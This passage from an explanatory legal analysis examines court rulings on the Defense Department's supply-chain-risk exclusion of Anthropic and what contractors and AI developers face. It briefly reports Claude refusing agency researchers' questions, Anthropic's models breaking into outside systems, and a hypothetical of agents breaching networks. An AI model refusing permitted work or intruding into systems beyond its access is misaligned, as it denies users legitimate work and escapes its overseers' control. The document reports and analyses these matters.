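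The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her reading of section 3252. It held that section 4713 is broader because it covers "any person", including a supplier that means no harm. According to Mondaq, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company does nothing further to the model. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because the case involved national security, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

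The judges had expressed this concern at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Henderson thought that section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252, and that Hegseth therefore had no power to use it here. She has a good argument from the wording, because "sabotage" implies intent and "otherwise manipulate", at the end of the same list, can be read to cover similar acts. The phrase "any person" still has a purpose under her interpretation, since a criminal or a disgruntled employee can plant malicious code without being an adversary of the United States. The majority can reply that Congress chose "manipulate" instead of "subvert", and that a model's refusal in combat could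 lead to deaths whatever its developer intended.

The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. These appear to be the same incidents that Lin considered and gave much less weight. In her account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The objection was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

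A model's refusal at the wrong moment is dangerous, and the department has good reason to test for it. But every leading model refuses some requests, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude itself was no riskier than other black-box models. Under the majority's interpretation, officials could make a similar case against almost any developer.

### Milder measures and skipped steps

Lin found no evidence that Hegseth had considered anything less drastic. In its documents, the department repeated the statute's phrase that less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available", but it did not discuss any such measures in its six identical letters to congressional committees. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which, as Lawfare noted, would not have required extraordinary powers.

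The department replied that ending its own purchases would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts. However, the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the department's concern may have been stronger than she allowed.

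The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* argued in the appeal that FASCSA gives reducing a risk priority over banning a supplier. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless accepted that the department had shown milder measures wouldn't work.

The department also skipped required procedures under both laws. Its regulations for section 3252 call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department said a reorganization had given his office this responsibility, but it had not changed the regulation. Under section 4713, the department failed to give Anthropic the advance notice the law requires.

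Lin considered the violations in her case serious. If the department had shown Anthropic the memo first, the company could have explained that it had no access to delivered models. She also ruled that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice before its exclusion, because the department had shown no emergency.

The D.C. Circuit called the missing notice harmless. It found that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The department issued a decision on reconsideration by early June, but the exclusion remained.

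That ruling is hard to reconcile with one the D.C. Circuit had made five weeks earlier. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had challenged its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. According to Lin, the court held on August 18 that the government should have notified Hesai beforehand, and would not presume that a chance to respond "would have had no effect". The court thus protected Hesai's right to advance notice more firmly than Anthropic's, though Anthropic's later chance to contest its exclusion may distinguish the cases.

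### A refused term or punishment for speech?

The government said the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this explanation. The court agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the department had taken action against the company, but saw no connection between the two. In April, the same judges had already identified Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, according to an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

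Anthropic said the government punished it for its views on AI safety. Lin agreed, mainly because of the government's statements. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth, in a post, accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a penalty, the government must prove it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Lin found that the government had not proved this. Anthropic had kept the two limits for two years while receiving security clearances and praise. The department also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract, which suggested to Lin that signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

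Lin also rejected the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as a customer. She thought that cutting Anthropic off from other companies and making a public example of it went beyond choosing a supplier. She would have ruled the same way under the lenient test, because a ban covering agencies with no national security role had little to do with the danger that Michael described. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer was reluctant to answer.

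The timing of the dispute supports both accounts. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and promised to carry it out only if Anthropic rejected the term, which fits the government's account. But the dispute had been in the news since January, and nobody in the department had called Anthropic a supply chain risk before then.

The courts were also reviewing different measures. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers defense contracts, and a disagreement over defense terms could plausibly explain it. Such a disagreement can't easily explain an order that applied to the arts agency's website, or a boycott by every company that sells to the military. Anthropic's refusal probably led Hegseth to exclude the company, and its public criticism made the penalty broader. The courts still disagree about whether speech played any part in the designations, and the difference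 between the two statutes doesn't resolve their disagreement.

Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies remain free to choose another supplier for lawful reasons. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not supported it well enough.

### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Foretek (2026) reports that on November 18 the government urged the judges to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. That position is surprising because the ruling lets agencies exclude an American supplier with no hostile intent under a law that covers the whole executive branch.

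The section 4713 designation remains in force unless a court or the Defense Department changes it. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the president's order, the boycott and the section 3252 designation, according to National Law Review. Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude, while the Defense Department can keep it out of its own contracts.

### What contractors must do

According to Mondaq, defense contractors don't have to stop using Claude until a contracting officer directs them to in writing, for example by adding the exclusion to a contract. Under two FAR clauses, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or its suppliers would use the banned products before bidding on work that the exclusion covers. During the contract, it must check the government's contractor database, the System for Award Management, for exclusion orders and report any banned product it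 has provided or used.

The exclusion applies to work on the contract rather than to the whole company. Suppose a firm uses Claude to write code for a missile-warning system, answer employees' questions about vacation and run a service for hospitals. If the exclusion applies to the missile-warning contract, the firm must stop using Claude for that work and check that its subcontractors have stopped too. It can probably continue the other uses, but it should keep records showing that they are separate.

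The department has left the rules unclear. As of October 19, it had not posted a formal exclusion order in the database, which Steptoe considers necessary for applying the exclusion broadly. It had also suggested that contractors couldn't use Claude on certain systems even for work outside their government contracts, a restriction Steptoe thinks may exceed the department's authority. National Law Review still advises contractors to treat the exclusion as "an active compliance requirement."

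Contractors have good reason to be cautious, because a false statement about their use of Claude could lead to a False Claims Act case. The exclusion affected work outside defense too. Even before Lin's first ruling, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

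### What other developers might learn

If the government's account is right, a developer may criticize military AI in public as long as it signs the term. A developer that refuses stands to lose more than the direct contract, because the department can also remove its model from other contractors' work. An official can see at once whether a company has signed, so *q*, the chance of being penalized for not complying, is close to 1. Careless safety testing is much harder to detect, so threatening an equally large penalty for it would have much less effect.

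A developer that believes Anthropic's account would keep its objections private. It might still retain some limits, however weak, as OpenAI did. Quiet negotiation may therefore achieve more than public refusal.

But privacy has a drawback for safety. Amodei told the department that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A buyer needs this information, and so do other users of the same model, who would not hear warnings given only in private.

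Developers may also conclude that the government will work with a company again if its model is powerful enough. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed collaborating on Anthropic's new Mythos model. NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic's products a risk weeks earlier. Mythos was valuable because it could find software vulnerabilities, so this episode rewarded Anthropic for capability rather than safety.

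### How other companies behaved afterward

OpenAI announced its defense agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so it must have done much of the negotiating before it saw the penalty. Other competitors later accepted similar terms. This is consistent with a successful threat, but these companies might have signed anyway. Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

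The appeals court records offer some evidence that competing frontier developers were cautious. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of filings shows no brief that any of them submitted in its own name. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) also supported Anthropic, on behalf of four technology industry groups. The developers may have feared the administration, preferred to let trade groups speak for them, or seen little reason to help a competitor.

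In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Trade groups reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment. These were arguments in a lawsuit and do not measure what companies later said or did.

Some later behavior suggests the effect was limited. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House accord on safety controls in September. They still supported safety measures in public, at least when the president did too. The accord contains no limits on military use, so signing it doesn't show whether another company would risk a refusal like Anthropic's.

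### What the dispute left out

Refusing to sell a model for certain uses is only one part of safety, because it restricts only customers who agree to the limit. Anthropic would need good security, testing and containment even if it never sold to the military.

A buyer can test the reason for only one of the two limits. The department could have checked Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons by measuring how often Claude misidentified targets, but no test of the model could settle his objection to mass surveillance. A safety standard could require developers to report their models' error rates to buyers without requiring them to share Anthropic's view of surveillance.

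Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was a safe developer. The department complained about the company's terms, its public statements, its hypothetical ability to interfere with Claude and a few disagreements over how agencies used Claude. It did not complain about poor testing for dangerous capabilities or weak protection of models from theft. While both cases were pending, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models. These seem more relevant to the security of government systems than a harsh press statement, but they were not the reason for the designations.

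The D.C. Circuit's ruling could help an agency exclude a developer for poor safety. Suppose a company's AI agents repeatedly broke into outside systems, and an agency planned to give those agents access to its network. The agency could argue under section 4713 that the agents might disrupt the network or extract data, without proving that the developer wanted them to. Section 4713 would be harder to use against a company whose public model helped people make biological weapons, because it protects agencies' technology and data rather than the public.

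The same ruling could also discourage safeguards. Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can count as "manipulation" if they might deny the government a function it needs. A developer that trained its model to refuse dangerous biology questions could then be excluded because the model also refused such questions from a military laboratory.
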